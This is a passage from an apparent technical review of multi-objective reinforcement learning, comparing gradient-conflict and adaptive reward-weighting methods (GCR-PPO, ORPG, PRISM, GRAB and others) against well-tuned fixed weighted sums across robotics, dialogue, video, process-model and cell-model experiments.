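GCR-PPO did better on 10 of the 13 tasks. Munn and colleagues report a one-sided p-value of 0.046 in the text and 0.04 in the abstract. A two-sided test would give about 0.09. On individual tasks, four improvements and one decline were statistically significant. The average gain was 4.6%, measured as the difference divided by the mean of the two scores. Most of that came from Humanoid and Digit, and the other eleven tasks gained an average of 0.6%.

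Tasks with more conflict tended to gain more, with a rank correlation of 0.74. This is indirect evidence that conflict limits PPO's performance. Munn and colleagues measured conflict while training with GCR-PPO, so we can't tell from these figures how much PPO encountered. Tasks whose rewards have more terms also have more pairs of terms that can conflict, and these tasks could be harder for PPO for other reasons.

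The IsaacLab rewards were already well tuned for PPO, so Munn and colleagues built harder tests by adding objectives to two humanoid tasks. In the running task, the robot could earn bonuses for a given stride length, energy use, hip height or arm position. In the throwing task, the bonuses covered six properties, including the timing of the release. GCR-PPO beat PPO in every running variant, with an average gain of 79.7%, but its average gain in throwing was only 2.6%. Within each task, the amount of conflict did not significantly predict the gain. Munn and colleagues explain that many combinations of objectives were impossible to satisfy, such as minimal energy use with the longest strides.

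Other runs tested the parts of the method separately. Without projection, the critic with separate outputs gained 2.1% on IsaacLab, nearly half of the full method's improvement. Projection without priorities gained 4.8% there, slightly more than the full method, but on the new tasks it gained only 30.5% in running and lost 65.0% in throwing. Removing conflicts symmetrically can therefore do considerable harm, and much of GCR-PPO's success on these tasks came from choosing which rewards take priority.

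That decision may have drawbacks on a real robot, where penalties on torque and joint limits help protect the hardware. Munn and colleagues report total reward, so a large gain on the task could hide an increase in one of the penalties.

GCR-PPO also takes longer to train. In the worst case, each iteration took 54% longer, which added about 47 minutes to the run. Almost all of the extra time went into resolving conflicts between pairs of gradients. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of reward terms, from 45 for 10 terms to 190 for 20.

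### Dialogue training with almost no conflict

Fang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on usefulness and harmlessness with their method, also called ORPG. It uses PCGrad when the two gradients conflict. When they don't, ORPG adjusts the balance between a long gradient and a short one, whereas PCGrad would just add them.

Let n₁ and n₂ be the lengths of the gradients, u₁ and u₂ the same gradients scaled to length 1, and c the cosine of the angle between them. ORPG starts from the plain sum s and a reference direction v in which the difference in length counts for less:

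s = n₁u₁ + n₂u₂

v = √n₁·u₁ + √n₂·u₂

It rescales v to the length of s, calls the result b, and mixes the two:

z = (1 − 0.25c)s + 0.25c·b

The update is z, rescaled to the length of s. The rule changes nothing if the gradients are perpendicular, equally long or parallel.

ORPG's adjustment is usually small. Suppose the two gradients have lengths of 4 and 1 and a cosine of 0.66. In the plain sum, the first contributes four times as much as the second. ORPG reduces this to about 3.5 times, which is equivalent to raising the second reward's weight by 14% in a fixed sum. Even with a tenfold difference in length, the adjustment is equivalent to a 32% increase.

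To test the two rules separately, Fang and colleagues trained four versions with separate gradients, three times each. The last two columns cover training steps 67 to 100.

| Version | Usefulness | Harmlessness | Average cosine | Updates with conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both rules (ORPG) | 5.589 | 6.904 | 0.27 | 19.1% |
| Compatible rule only | 5.563 | 6.859 | 0.40 | 12.5% |
| Conflict rule only (PCGrad) | 5.212 | 6.710 | 0.52 | 0% |
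| Plain sum of gradients | 5.193 | 6.695 | 0.52 | 0% |

No version had conflicting updates in the first two-thirds of training, when the average cosine was between 0.58 and 0.69. The PCGrad version had none throughout training, so it was doing the same thing as the plain sum, and the small difference between their scores is noise. Removing the compatible rule from ORPG lowered usefulness by 0.38 points and harmlessness by 0.19, while removing the conflict rule lowered them by only 0.03 and 0.05.

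These results count against the claim that gradient conflict is the main reason fixed sums do badly. The plain sum had no conflicts, yet ORPG beat it on both rewards, and the two best versions were the only ones with conflicts. As noted earlier, gradients tend to oppose each other near the maximum of a weighted sum, so the conflicts in these runs look more like a sign that training had progressed than a cause of poor results.

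This result may not generalise to other prompts. Fang and colleagues trained on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, where being useful rarely requires being harmful. The GAPO experiments used prompts from safety data, and training on them for helpfulness alone sharply lowered harmlessness. A positive cosine for a whole batch can also hide conflicts on individual prompts, because the gradient averages over all of them.

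It is also surprising that so small an adjustment had such a large effect. Halving the mixing strength from 0.25 to 0.125 kept about three-quarters of the usefulness gain over the plain sum, and doubling it gave a slightly lower score than the default. If rebalancing fully explained the gain, a moderate change in the fixed weights might work as well, but Fang and colleagues kept both weights at 1. ORPG's reported variation between runs is also oddly small. Its three usefulness scores have a standard deviation of 0.0004, compared with 0.073 for the plain sum. On one test set, the harmlessness scores from its three training runs varied less than those from three evaluations of the unchanged starting model.

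Part of ORPG's lead over other methods does not come from its rules for combining gradients. The best of GRPO, GDPO and GD²PO scored 5.174 for usefulness and 6.458 for harmlessness. Simply summing the separate gradients already scored 0.24 higher on harmlessness. This approach clips each reward's objective separately and scales advantages differently from those three methods, and either difference could explain the higher score.

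The same pattern is clearer in mathematics, where Fang and colleagues rewarded correct answers and responses of up to 4,000 tokens.

| Training | Accuracy | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 65.5% | 3,165 |
| GRPO | 60.7% | 1,568 |
| GDPO | 59.4% | 1,392 |
| Plain sum of separate gradients | 66.0% | 2,400 |
| ORPG | 66.7% | 2,554 |

ORPG was six points more accurate than GRPO, but only 0.6 points more accurate than the plain sum. This is probably because the ORPG and plain-sum runs both compared lengths only among correct answers and gave wrong answers a length advantage of zero. This method resembles the gates that protected correctness in earlier experiments, and it works without a special rule for combining gradients. Training ORPG for 100 steps took 175 GPU-hours, but there is no matching figure for ordinary GRPO.

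### Separate policies for separate rewards

*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) introduces PRISM, which trains a separate "positive" policy for each reward and a single "negative" policy that learns what failure on any of the rewards looks like. It combines the policies' predictions to generate each token.

If μ is the current policy, the ideal positive policy for reward k is proportional to μ·e^(ηR_k), the same idealised step that leads to the covariance law. PRISM combines the policies as

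π ∝ π₁^α₁ · π₂^α₂ / π₋^γ, with α₁ + α₂ − γ = 1

where π₋ is the negative policy. For example, suppose one policy gives a long correct answer 60% of the time, a short wrong one 10% and a short correct one 30%, while the other policy gives them 10%, 60% and 30%. With α₁ = α₂ = ½ and γ = 0, the combination gives them 31%, 31% and 38%. The short correct answer becomes the most likely because neither policy considers it improbable.

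A fixed weighted sum would do the same. Without the negative policy, multiplying the ideal policies gives μ·e^(η(α₁R₁ + α₂R₂)), which is the idealised step on the weighted sum. Mixing policies this way therefore has the same objective as mixing rewards. PRISM's objective differs because the negative policy penalises an output with advantages of +2 and −2 more than one with advantages of 0 and 0. The practical method also combines the policies token by token, which only approximates multiplying the probabilities of whole responses.

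PRISM's policies aren't fully separate either. Training a complete model for each reward would take a lot of compute, so they all share one network, and a short learned prefix selects the policy. Every positive policy updates the shared network, so their gradients can still conflict there. Liang and colleagues don't report measuring whether they do.

Small models were trained to answer science questions, with rewards for correctness and format. The largest improvement was on DeepSeek-R1-1.5B. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the share of its answers that were both correct and properly formatted was 6.3% with GRPO on the plain sum of the rewards, 8.7% with GDPO and 28.4% with PRISM. Most of PRISM's gain over GRPO came from better formatting, as the share of properly formatted answers rose from 17.0% to 81.3% while accuracy rose from 29.5% to 33.0%.

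Gains were smaller on the other models. On Qwen2.5-3B, PRISM scored 69.3 overall, compared with 68.7 for the plain sum. The paper reports an eight-point lead over the best alternative on Qwen2.5-1.5B, but this seems to include an arithmetic error. The three GPQA scores in that row average 47.6, not the printed 58.45, and correcting the average would reduce the lead to about 2.6 points.

The tool-use results let readers check how much the separate policies contributed. Strict accuracy requires the correct tool call in the required format.

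| Training (Qwen2.5-3B) | Correct format | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO on the plain sum | 64.4% | 27.8% |
| GDPO | 93.8% | 36.4% |
| PRISM with one shared positive policy | 94.0% | 34.4% |
| PRISM | 95.2% | 36.2% |

When PRISM used a shared positive policy instead of separate ones, its format score fell by about one point and its accuracy by about two, but it still scored far higher than the plain sum. GDPO did about as well as PRISM with a single policy. Both methods standardise each reward separately, which probably explains most of PRISM's lead over GRPO. In dialogue, PRISM scored slightly higher than the plain sum for both usefulness and harmlessness on all three test sets. None of these results have error bars.

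PRISM also lets users change the weights after training. Raising the weight on correctness, format or reasoning length increased the corresponding score. However, a model trained on three rewards has to run four policies for every token. Liang and colleagues ran them in parallel, which raised the time per response only from 2.01 to 2.12 seconds on eight H800 GPUs. Computation still grows with the number of policies, so a heavily loaded server could slow down more.

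### Whether projection respects the designer's weights

A designer who chooses a weighted sum has already decided how much of one reward to give up for another. For a small step of a given length, following the gradient of that sum raises it faster than moving in any other direction. In the table of directions, PCGrad raises the equal-weight sum by 1.25 per unit of step length, compared with 1.58 for the gradient of the sum itself.

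Projection can also stop the policy at a point that scores poorly on the designer's sum. In the earlier example with a single parameter θ, J₁ was highest at θ = 1 and J₂ at θ = −1. Between those points the gradients are exactly opposed, so PCGrad cancels both and MGDA finds a combination of length zero. A policy that starts at 0.4 stays there under either method, whatever the weights, while training on the equal-weight sum would take it to 0. If J₁ has priority, the policy goes to 1, and the weight on J₂ has no effect. Large networks have many more directions to move in, but both methods can still stop at any point where the two gradients are exactly opposed.

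In the robot experiments, GCR-PPO and PPO received the same reward terms, and GCR-PPO often achieved a higher total. On the humanoid task, for example, it scored 330 and PPO scored 277. PPO had therefore not reached the maximum of its own objective, the total reward the designer specified, and GCR-PPO got closer by following a different update direction. This is possible because the best direction for one small step may not lead to the best policy after thousands of noisy steps.

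Another reply is to build the designer's preferences into the way the gradients are combined. Priorities do this when one reward clearly matters more, and P-GAPO does it by scaling the gradients to equal length and then weighting them. These weights work differently from weights on the rewards. If one reward's gradient shrinks because there is little left to gain, P-GAPO scales it back up, while a sum of the rewards with fixed weights would let its influence fade.

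Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, accept the objection and limit how far the update can depart from the weighted sum. They build on CAGrad, an earlier method that starts from the weighted gradient g₀ and searches nearby for a direction d that improves the worst-off objective as much as possible:

|d − g₀| ≤ c|g₀|, with c below 1

In the two-gradient example, with equal weights and c = 0.5, this changes the update from (1.5, 0.5) to about (0.94, 1.06). J₂ then rises at a rate of 0.12 instead of falling at a rate of 1, and J₁ still rises, at a rate of 3.76.

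The correction is a weighted mix of the objectives' gradients, and it can favour an objective that the user cares little about. Chen and colleagues therefore cap each weight in the correction at the user's weight for that objective. If the user's weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and CAGrad would use correction weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the cap reduces the second to 0.2, so both gradients have equal weight in the correction. The correction's overall length stays the same.

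They prove that, with exact gradients and small enough steps, any point the method converges to is a stationary point of the weighted objective. In the one-parameter example, the method would move from 0.4 to 0, as the plain sum does. Their method learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses instead of by reinforcement learning, so the proof does not directly cover GRPO or PPO. Fang and colleagues tried ordinary CAGrad in their dialogue experiments. It scored 5.183 for usefulness and 6.626 for harmlessness, no better than the plain sum of gradients.

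The proof also limits what such a correction can achieve. If the correction can settle only where the plain fixed-weight sum could also settle, it can help only by reaching a better one of those points or getting there sooner. Testing this would require runs with that sum, using the same step sizes and as much tuning of the weights as the new method.

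## Changing the fixed weights: video reasoning, process models and cell models

Several of the failures described above shrank when researchers chose different fixed weights. Raising one weight by 50% restored most of an image model's prompt-following, and in *Safe RLHF* moderate penalties on harm worked better than extreme ones. Before adopting a method that adjusts weights or gradients, a developer should check whether a better fixed ratio would work as well, although some compromises between the two rewards may be impossible to reach with any fixed ratio.

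### Compromises that no fixed weights can select

Suppose a model can learn one of three policies. The last three columns give the weighted sum for different weights on accuracy and brevity.

| Policy | Accuracy | Brevity | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Middling | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Curt | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.66 |

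No policy dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front, but the middling policy never has the highest weighted sum. If accuracy has weight w and brevity 1 − w, the thorough policy scores 0.1 + 0.8w and the curt one 0.9 − 0.8w. These scores average 0.5, so at least one is always higher than the middling policy's 0.45. On a graph of the two rewards, the middling policy lies below the straight line joining the other two, in a concave part of the front, and maximizing a weighted sum can't select such a point. If it scored 0.55 on both rewards, it would lie above the line and have the highest sum for any w between about 0.44 and 0.56.

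*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this limitation as its main theoretical argument for changing the weights during training.

The limitation disappears if the model can choose between policies at random. A model that gives thorough and curt answers equally often averages 0.5 on both rewards, which dominates the middling policy. Changing the odds moves the averages along the straight line between the two policies' rewards. Random mixing therefore makes the set of attainable averages convex, and every point on the front of a convex set maximises some weighted sum.

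Even so, maximizing the sum may not favor that point. At equal weights, the thorough policy, the curt policy and every mixture of them score 0.5, so training does not favor the even mixture. At any other weights, either the thorough or the curt policy scores highest. A KL penalty can break the tie, as it did in the earlier example of answering or refusing a dangerous request.

How far this applies to a neural network depends on what the network can represent. A language model samples its responses at random, and for a single prompt its token probabilities can express any mixture of two policies. A network of limited size may only approximate the mixture across all prompts, so the set of outcomes it can reach may still have concave parts. A developer can avoid this by keeping both trained models and picking one at random for each request. A model that always outputs its most likely answer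 can't randomise, but it can answer some prompts thoroughly and others curtly, which has nearly the same effect when averaged over many prompts.

Mixing helps only if the goal is a good average across responses. Someone who needs every response to be reasonably accurate and reasonably short gains nothing from a model that switches between extremes, and might prefer the middling policy. That person would need to change how each response is rewarded, for example with the gate that rewarded brevity only when the answer was correct.

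Lu and colleagues also argue that the objectives depend on a model's parameters in a highly non-linear way, so no single set of weights can find the best trade-offs. But this non-linearity doesn't make the front concave. Suppose a model with one parameter θ gives a thorough answer with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and a curt answer otherwise. Both rewards are then S-shaped functions of θ, but the outcomes still lie on a straight line. Non-linearity can trap training at a poor solution, but this can happen with adaptive methods too.

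Changing the weights also doesn't automatically solve the problem when the front really is concave. At a point in a concave part, the weights that balance the two gradients make the weighted sum a local minimum along the front, so a small move in either direction raises it. If an adaptive method's weights settle, training will tend to drift away from that point. The method has to keep correcting the weights to hold the policy there.

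### Four fixed settings for video reasoning

In *When Rewards Disagree*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared several fixed weightings with an adaptive method on questions about videos. Their model, based on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, writes a timeline of events, reasons from it and then answers. It earns up to 1 point each for format, task performance and length. When the question asks when something happens, the task reward is the overlap between the predicted and true time spans, divided by the total time they cover. The length reward is 1 for responses up to 1,596 tokens and falls linearly to zero at 4,096.

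Only the ratios of the weights matter under GRPO, so with three rewards there are two ratios to choose. The sweep mainly varied the ratio of the length weight to the task weight. The results below are for Charades-TimeLens, a set of 3,363 questions about short videos of everyday activities. Accuracy is the percentage of answers whose overlap with the true time span, on the measure above, is at least half. Each result is the mean of three runs.

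| Format : task : length | Accuracy | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 38.2 | 1,174 |
| 1 : 2 : 0 | 42.1 | 1,180 |
| 1 : 2 : 1 | 42.9 | 931 |
| 1 : 1 : 1 | 40.6 | 846 |
| 1 : 2 : 4 | 37.8 | 468 |
| GRAB (adaptive) | 43.4 | 579 |

Changing the fixed weights moved accuracy by about five points and response length by a factor of 2.5. Only the 1:2:4 run shows competitive degradation, and it is mild. Its responses became 60% shorter while accuracy fell 0.4 points below its starting level. The 1:2:1 run gave shorter and slightly more accurate responses than the run with no length reward, so accuracy and brevity do not compete at every weighting.

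Group-Relative Advantage Balancing (GRAB) sets new weights for each prompt. It standardises each reward across the 16 responses and finds the correlations between rewards. It then chooses non-negative weights that add up to 1 and minimise

αᵀCα

where α is the list of weights and C is the table of correlations. This quantity is the variance of the weighted sum of standardised rewards. The rule is MGDA's shortest combination, applied to rewards instead of gradients. GRAB applies the chosen weights to the original rewards and standardises the total, as GRPO does.

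For example, if format is uncorrelated with the other two rewards, and task and length have a correlation of −0.5, the weights are 0.2 for format and 0.4 each for task and length. If the correlation were +0.5, they would be about 0.43 for format and 0.29 each for task and length. GRAB therefore gives more weight to rewards that conflict and less to rewards that duplicate each other. If only two rewards vary within a group, each gets a weight of ½ whatever their correlation, so GRAB does the same as equal fixed weights. With only two rewards in total, it would always match GRPO on an equal sum.

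GRAB was half a point more accurate than the best fixed setting and used 38% fewer tokens. The accuracy gain is about twice the standard deviation between runs (0.25 for GRAB and 0.30 for the fixed setting), but with only three runs of each, it could still be due to chance. The difference in tokens is far too large to be noise. GRAB beat the 1:2:1 setting on seven of nine accuracy measures across four benchmarks and used 13% to 39% fewer tokens.

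GRAB also needed less tuning. Li, Guo and colleagues tried four settings to find the best fixed weights in their sweep, whereas GRAB has no reward weights to choose because it calculates them. The calculation took one millisecond of a 211-second training step.

The sweep is sparsest where a fixed weighting would be most likely to match GRAB, with no setting between 1:2:1, which averaged 931 tokens, and 1:2:4, which averaged 468. Fixed weights could reach an accuracy of at least 39.0 at GRAB's average of 579 tokens, by randomly sending 76% of requests to the 1:2:4 model and the rest to the 1:2:1 model. A single run with intermediate weights could do better, but it would need 4.4 points more accuracy than this mixture to match GRAB.

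A run with a Lagrange multiplier suggests that this would be difficult. The format and task weights stayed at 1 and 2, while the length weight changed during training to meet a target. Li, Guo and colleagues tuned the target so that the final responses would be about as long as GRAB's. The responses reached 556 tokens, with an accuracy of 40.2.

A better control would fix the weights at GRAB's own averages. When all three rewards varied, its weights averaged 0.15 for format, 0.39 for the task and 0.46 for length. Scaled to give the task a weight of 2, that is roughly 0.8:2:2.4, which falls inside the gap in the sweep. The task and length weights varied little between prompts, with standard deviations of 0.06 and 0.07, so this control would resemble GRAB on most prompts. If it matched GRAB's results, the benefit would come from finding a good ratio rather than from changing the ratio for each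 prompt.

### Tripling one weight for process models

Giving a reward more weight can also fail to raise its score. This happened when Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B to turn written descriptions of business procedures into flowcharts, known as process models (*Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

They scored each flowchart from 0 to 1 on syntax, readability and faithfulness, which the paper calls syntactic, pragmatic and semantic quality. The syntax score is the average of 16 measures of whether the flowchart follows the notation's rules, such as whether every split in the flow has a matching join. The readability score is the average of 15 measures of complexity, with simpler flowcharts generally scoring higher. The faithfulness score is the average of seven measures of similarity to a reference flowchart.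 The reward was a weighted sum of the three scores, or −1 if the output was not a valid flowchart.

The runs used GSPO, a relative of GRPO that clips updates for whole responses instead of single tokens. Each run made one pass through 1,552 examples, with four attempts per description. One run weighted the three scores equally, and three other runs gave one score three times the weight of each of the other two. The table shows runs that started from models already fine-tuned on example flowcharts. The scores are averages over the valid outputs for 105 test descriptions, with one attempt at each.

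| Model and weighting | Syntax | Readability | Faithfulness | Valid outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before reinforcement learning | 0.824 | 0.794 | 0.561 | 36 |
| Equal | 0.926 | 0.934 | 0.594 | 102 |
| Syntax tripled | 0.662 | 0.884 | 0.551 | 82 |
| Readability tripled | 0.871 | 0.813 | 0.593 | 82 |
| Faithfulness tripled | 0.801 | 0.822 | 0.564 | 38 |
| Qwen, before reinforcement learning | 0.869 | 0.807 | 0.595 | 78 |
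| Equal | 0.888 | 0.923 | 0.567 | 101 |
| Syntax tripled | 0.881 | 0.930 | 0.585 | 99 |
| Readability tripled | 0.812 | 0.946 | 0.592 | 102 |
| Faithfulness tripled | 0.816 | 0.962 | 0.548 | 92 |

On Llama, the equal-weight run had the highest average on all three qualities and produced the most valid flowcharts. Tripling the weight on syntax lowered the syntax score by 0.264. This can't be a trade-off between objectives, because the equal-weight run scores higher even on the reward that the syntax-weighted run was trained on (0.81 versus 0.32, if each invalid output counts as −1). The model scored −0.39 on that reward before reinforcement learning, so training with the syntax-weighted reward raised it, mostly by producing more valid outputs, but left it far below the maximum.

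On Qwen, tripling the weight on readability raised readability and faithfulness by about 0.02 each but lowered syntax by nearly 0.08. Tripling the weight on faithfulness raised readability but slightly lowered faithfulness. Tripling the weight on syntax did not significantly change syntax.

Rombach and colleagues offer two explanations. First, a dominant weight makes the ranking of the four attempts depend on a single score, which may barely differ between them, so the updates become noisy. Second, all three scores depend on the same flowchart, so optimising hard for one can damage the structure that the others depend on. They also note that simplifying a flowchart is an easy way to gain reward, which could explain why readability rose on Qwen whichever score they emphasised.

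The noise explanation is hard to reconcile with how the weighted sum works. If two attempts differ by 0.01 on syntax and 0.05 on readability, the weights of 0.6 and 0.2 turn these into differences of 0.006 and 0.010. The readability difference is still larger and determines the ranking, so a score that barely varies has little influence even with a large weight.

Chance is at least as plausible an explanation on Llama. Rombach and colleagues trained a second equal-weight version using separately written code for the same reward, and it scored 0.869 on syntax instead of 0.926. The difference was much larger when they skipped the fine-tuning on flowcharts and started from the original Llama model. One equal-weight run then scored 0.839 on syntax with 39 valid outputs, and the other scored 0.664 with 88. The run that scored 0.664 had almost the same three averages as the syntax-weighted run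 in the table, so Llama can reach those averages without extra weight on syntax. The paper's significance tests account for variation between test descriptions but not between training runs.

Equal weights weren't always best, either. When training started from the original Llama model, tripling the weight on faithfulness gave scores of 0.867 for syntax, 0.935 for readability and 0.588 for faithfulness, with 93 valid outputs. This beat the 0.664 run on every measure. When training started from the original Qwen model, the same weighting produced the study's highest syntax score, 0.928.

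The penalty for invalid outputs also mattered, but only on Qwen. Changing it from −1 to 0 in the fine-tuned model's equal-weight run lowered syntax from 0.888 to 0.750 and raised readability from 0.923 to 0.964. Without the penalty, the model used the same simple structure for every description. Rombach and colleagues suggest that the penalty normally prevents this by forcing the model to find valid flowcharts for varied procedures. Yet the run without the penalty produced slightly more valid outputs, 104 compared with 101.

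Standardising the scores is another possible explanation. Suppose three valid attempts score 0.80, 0.78 and 0.76 and the fourth is invalid. The invalid attempt's advantage is −1.73 whether the penalty is −1 or 0, so the larger penalty doesn't discourage it more. But the larger penalty shrinks the gap in advantage between the best and worst valid attempts from 0.12 to 0.05. This weakens the pressure towards simpler flowcharts in any group with an invalid attempt. With one run for each setting, though, chance could also explain the difference.

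### Cell models where fixed sums mostly worked

Biologists use cell models to predict what happens to cells when a gene is disrupted or a drug is added. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CellRFT*, trained a diffusion model that predicts gene activity after a gene has been disrupted. They used 11 measures of prediction quality as rewards and grouped them into three categories:

- one measure of how well the predicted changes in gene activity correlate with the real ones
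- three measures of whether the predicted response can be matched to the right disruption
- seven measures of whether the model identifies the affected genes and how they change

These measures apply to a population of cells, so the model generated six sets of 32 cells for each disruption, and all the cells in a set shared that set's advantage. CellRFT averages the rewards within each category and then averages the three categories. This is a fixed weighted sum, with weights of 1/3 for the single correlation measure, 1/9 for each matching measure and 1/21 for each gene measure. A flat average instead gives every measure a weight of 1/11, so the seven gene measures together get 64% of the weight and the correlation measure gets 9%.

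Training on each reward alone improved that reward but usually made some of the others worse. Only the overlap between predicted and actual affected genes improved all 11 measures when used alone. Combining categories removed some of the conflicts. Training on only the gene measures weakened matching, and training on only the matching measures lowered recall, the share of affected genes that the model finds. Training on both together improved all 11 measures, which no other pair of categories did.

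With all 11 rewards, the category-balanced average also improved every measure. Its mean gain was 6.5 points (hundredths on each measure's own scale), compared with 5.9 for the flat average and 5.2 for gene overlap alone. The better weights therefore helped a little, but a single well-chosen reward achieved 80% of the gain.

The mean gain weights all 11 measures equally, as the flat average did in training. The flat run therefore scored lower on its own objective than a run trained with other weights. The difference is small, and Yan and colleagues don't report repeated runs that would show whether it is more than noise.

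The category-balanced weights worked less well from a different starting point. Yan and colleagues applied them to two versions of the diffusion model, one trained from scratch and one pretrained on additional data and then fine-tuned.

| Measure | From scratch: before | After | Pretrained: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of changes | 0.340 | 0.405 | 0.376 | 0.409 |
| Overlap of affected genes | 0.190 | 0.236 | 0.214 | 0.239 |
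| Precision on affected genes | 0.174 | 0.196 | 0.192 | 0.201 |
| Matching (L1 distance) | 0.690 | 0.759 | 0.758 | 0.742 |
| Matching (L2 distance) | 0.700 | 0.768 | 0.762 | 0.748 |
| Matching (cosine) | 0.575 | 0.697 | 0.639 | 0.611 |

On the pretrained model, the gene measures in the table improved, but all three matching measures fell, even though together they had a third of the weight. This fits the definition of competitive degradation. The drops are small, but they show that weights that suit one version of a model can fail on another.

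Yan and colleagues also tried a smaller set of four rewards that included recall. Recall rose from 0.382 to 0.833, while precision and the correlation of changes fell below their starting levels. A model can raise recall just by predicting that more genes are affected, so recall is another easy reward. The averaging rule gave recall a third of the total weight and precision a sixth. Training on the other three rewards, without recall, improved 10 of the 11 measures. Yan and colleagues didn't test recall with a smaller weight.

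*CellFluxRL* (Wu, Su and colleagues, 2026) also reports success with a weighted sum, using seven rewards for generated images of cells treated with drugs. One reward uses a classifier to check whether the cells show the drug's expected effect. Another checks whether each nucleus lies inside its cell, and a third checks whether the nucleus is as round as it should be. The other four compare the sizes and numbers of nuclei and cell bodies with those in real images. The resulting model scored higher than the original on all seven rewards.

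Wu and colleagues argue that the rewards don't conflict with the original goal of imitating real cells, because each one describes a property that real cells have. The same argument suggests that the rewards need not conflict with one another, because real cells have all these properties together, so a realistic image should do reasonably well on every reward. When a developer asks for thorough answers in under 200 tokens, there is no such example that does well on both thoroughness and length.

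Gains on all seven rewards don't prove that the images became more realistic, though. For a property such as nucleus size, the reward is

r = −(s − μ)² / σ²

where s is the value in the generated image, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation in real images of cells given drugs of the same type. Real images average −1 on this reward because they vary. A model that gives every image exactly the average nucleus size scores 0, so it beats real cells by removing their natural variation. The objective limits how far the model can drift from the original, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

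### Rewarding progress on the Pareto front

Lu and colleagues developed two methods for changing rewards during training. The first relies on hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of outcomes a set of models covers. With two objectives, it is the area of all outcomes that at least one model matches or beats on both, measured from a chosen low point. For example, models scoring (0.8, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.7) cover an area of 0.47 from (0, 0). Adding a model that scores (0.7, 0.6) raises this to 0.51, so its contribution is 0.04.

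After each training step, the method evaluates the model on validation problems and calculates its contribution ΔHV to the hypervolume of the earlier ones. It then multiplies every reward in the next step by

0.5 + 1.5·tanh(ΔHV)

The factor is 0.5 if the new model adds nothing and approaches 2 for a very large contribution. In the example it is 0.56.

This factor doesn't change the ratio between the objectives. It has no effect under ordinary GRPO, because every response in a step gets the same factor and dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. In REINFORCE and RLOO, policy-gradient methods that normally skip this division, the factor changes the size of the update, much as adjusting the learning rate would.

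Lu and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-8B with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity on mathematics problems. They used three sets of weights, which gave accuracy a half, a third and a quarter of the total, and split the rest equally between the other two rewards. The table shows how the results changed when they added the hypervolume factor. Accuracy and clarity are in percentage points, and each result is an average over the non-dominated checkpoints.

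| Algorithm | Weight on accuracy | Accuracy | Tokens | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1/2 | +1.8 | −82 | +0.8 |
| GRPO | 1/3 | −0.7 | −4 | +2.0 |
| GRPO | 1/4 | +0.3 | +81 | −0.3 |
| REINFORCE | 1/2 | +1.6 | −10 | +1.1 |
| REINFORCE | 1/3 | −1.0 | −35 | −1.6 |
| REINFORCE | 1/4 | +1.2 | −58 | +1.5 |
| RLOO | 1/2 | +0.2 | +136 | −2.5 |
| RLOO | 1/3 | +0.3 | −81 | +1.5 |
| RLOO | 1/4 | +1.3 | +135 | +1.3 |

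The factor improved all three objectives in four of the nine comparisons. But if the GRPO runs used the usual standardisation, the differences in the first three rows can only be noise, and the changes in accuracy under the other two algorithms are no larger than these differences. The table therefore gives little reason to think that the method beats a fixed weighted sum.

PAMA, another adaptive method, applies the MGDA rule to language models and did much worse than the fixed weights. With GRPO, it reached 36% accuracy, while each fixed weighting reached at least 83%. Its responses averaged 1,936 tokens, compared with about 700 or fewer for the fixed weightings. Lu and colleagues wrote their own version of PAMA because the original code was not public, so the result may understate the method's performance.

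Their second method does change the ratios. It uses the gradients to estimate how much the learning of each objective contributes to overall improvement, then shifts weight accordingly. Lu and colleagues report that under GRPO its Pareto fronts dominated those of the three fixed weightings. However, those weightings covered only a narrow range, with the weight on accuracy running from a quarter to a half and conciseness and clarity always weighted equally. A developer tuning a fixed sum would probably also vary the balance between conciseness and clarity.

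### The case for a well-tuned fixed sum

A similar dispute arose earlier in multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks. Researchers had developed methods such as PCGrad to manage conflicts between the tasks, but two papers in 2022 argued that much of these methods' apparent advantage came from weak baselines. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues) found that adding the tasks' losses, combined with standard techniques for regularising and stabilising training, matched or beat the specialised methods. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues) found that the specialised methods did no better than fixed weighted sums with well-chosen weights.

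Kurin and colleagues also tested reinforcement learning, using simulated robot arms that learned several manipulation tasks. A robot opening a drawer earns nothing for pressing a button, so these tasks compete only through the network's shared parameters. When two rewards score the same output, raising one can also lower the other, and better optimisation won't remove that conflict.

Later work with several rewards per output supports part of the defence. In dialogue training, PCGrad did no better than a plain sum of the gradients because the gradients had no conflicts to remove. Removing conflicts also helped little on most robot tasks with rewards already tuned for PPO. Yuan and colleagues improved accuracy, format and length together just by doubling the weight on accuracy relative to the other two.

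Tuning the weights also has limits. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, the smaller model collapsed at every tested weight for the reward for negative answers. The GRAB experiment challenges fixed weights more directly because it compares an adaptive method with several fixed settings on the same task, with three runs of each. GRAB's large saving in tokens is the strongest evidence here against fixed weights, although the most promising part of the range of fixed settings remains untested.

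A fairer comparison would give both approaches the same number of training runs. If GRAB needs one run and a sweep needs four, the developer could use the other three to tune GRAB's settings, or to repeat it and keep the best model. A fairer comparison would also choose the weights on different problems from those in the final test. Li, Guo and colleagues ran their sweep on the same benchmark they used to compare the methods, which if anything favours the best fixed setting.
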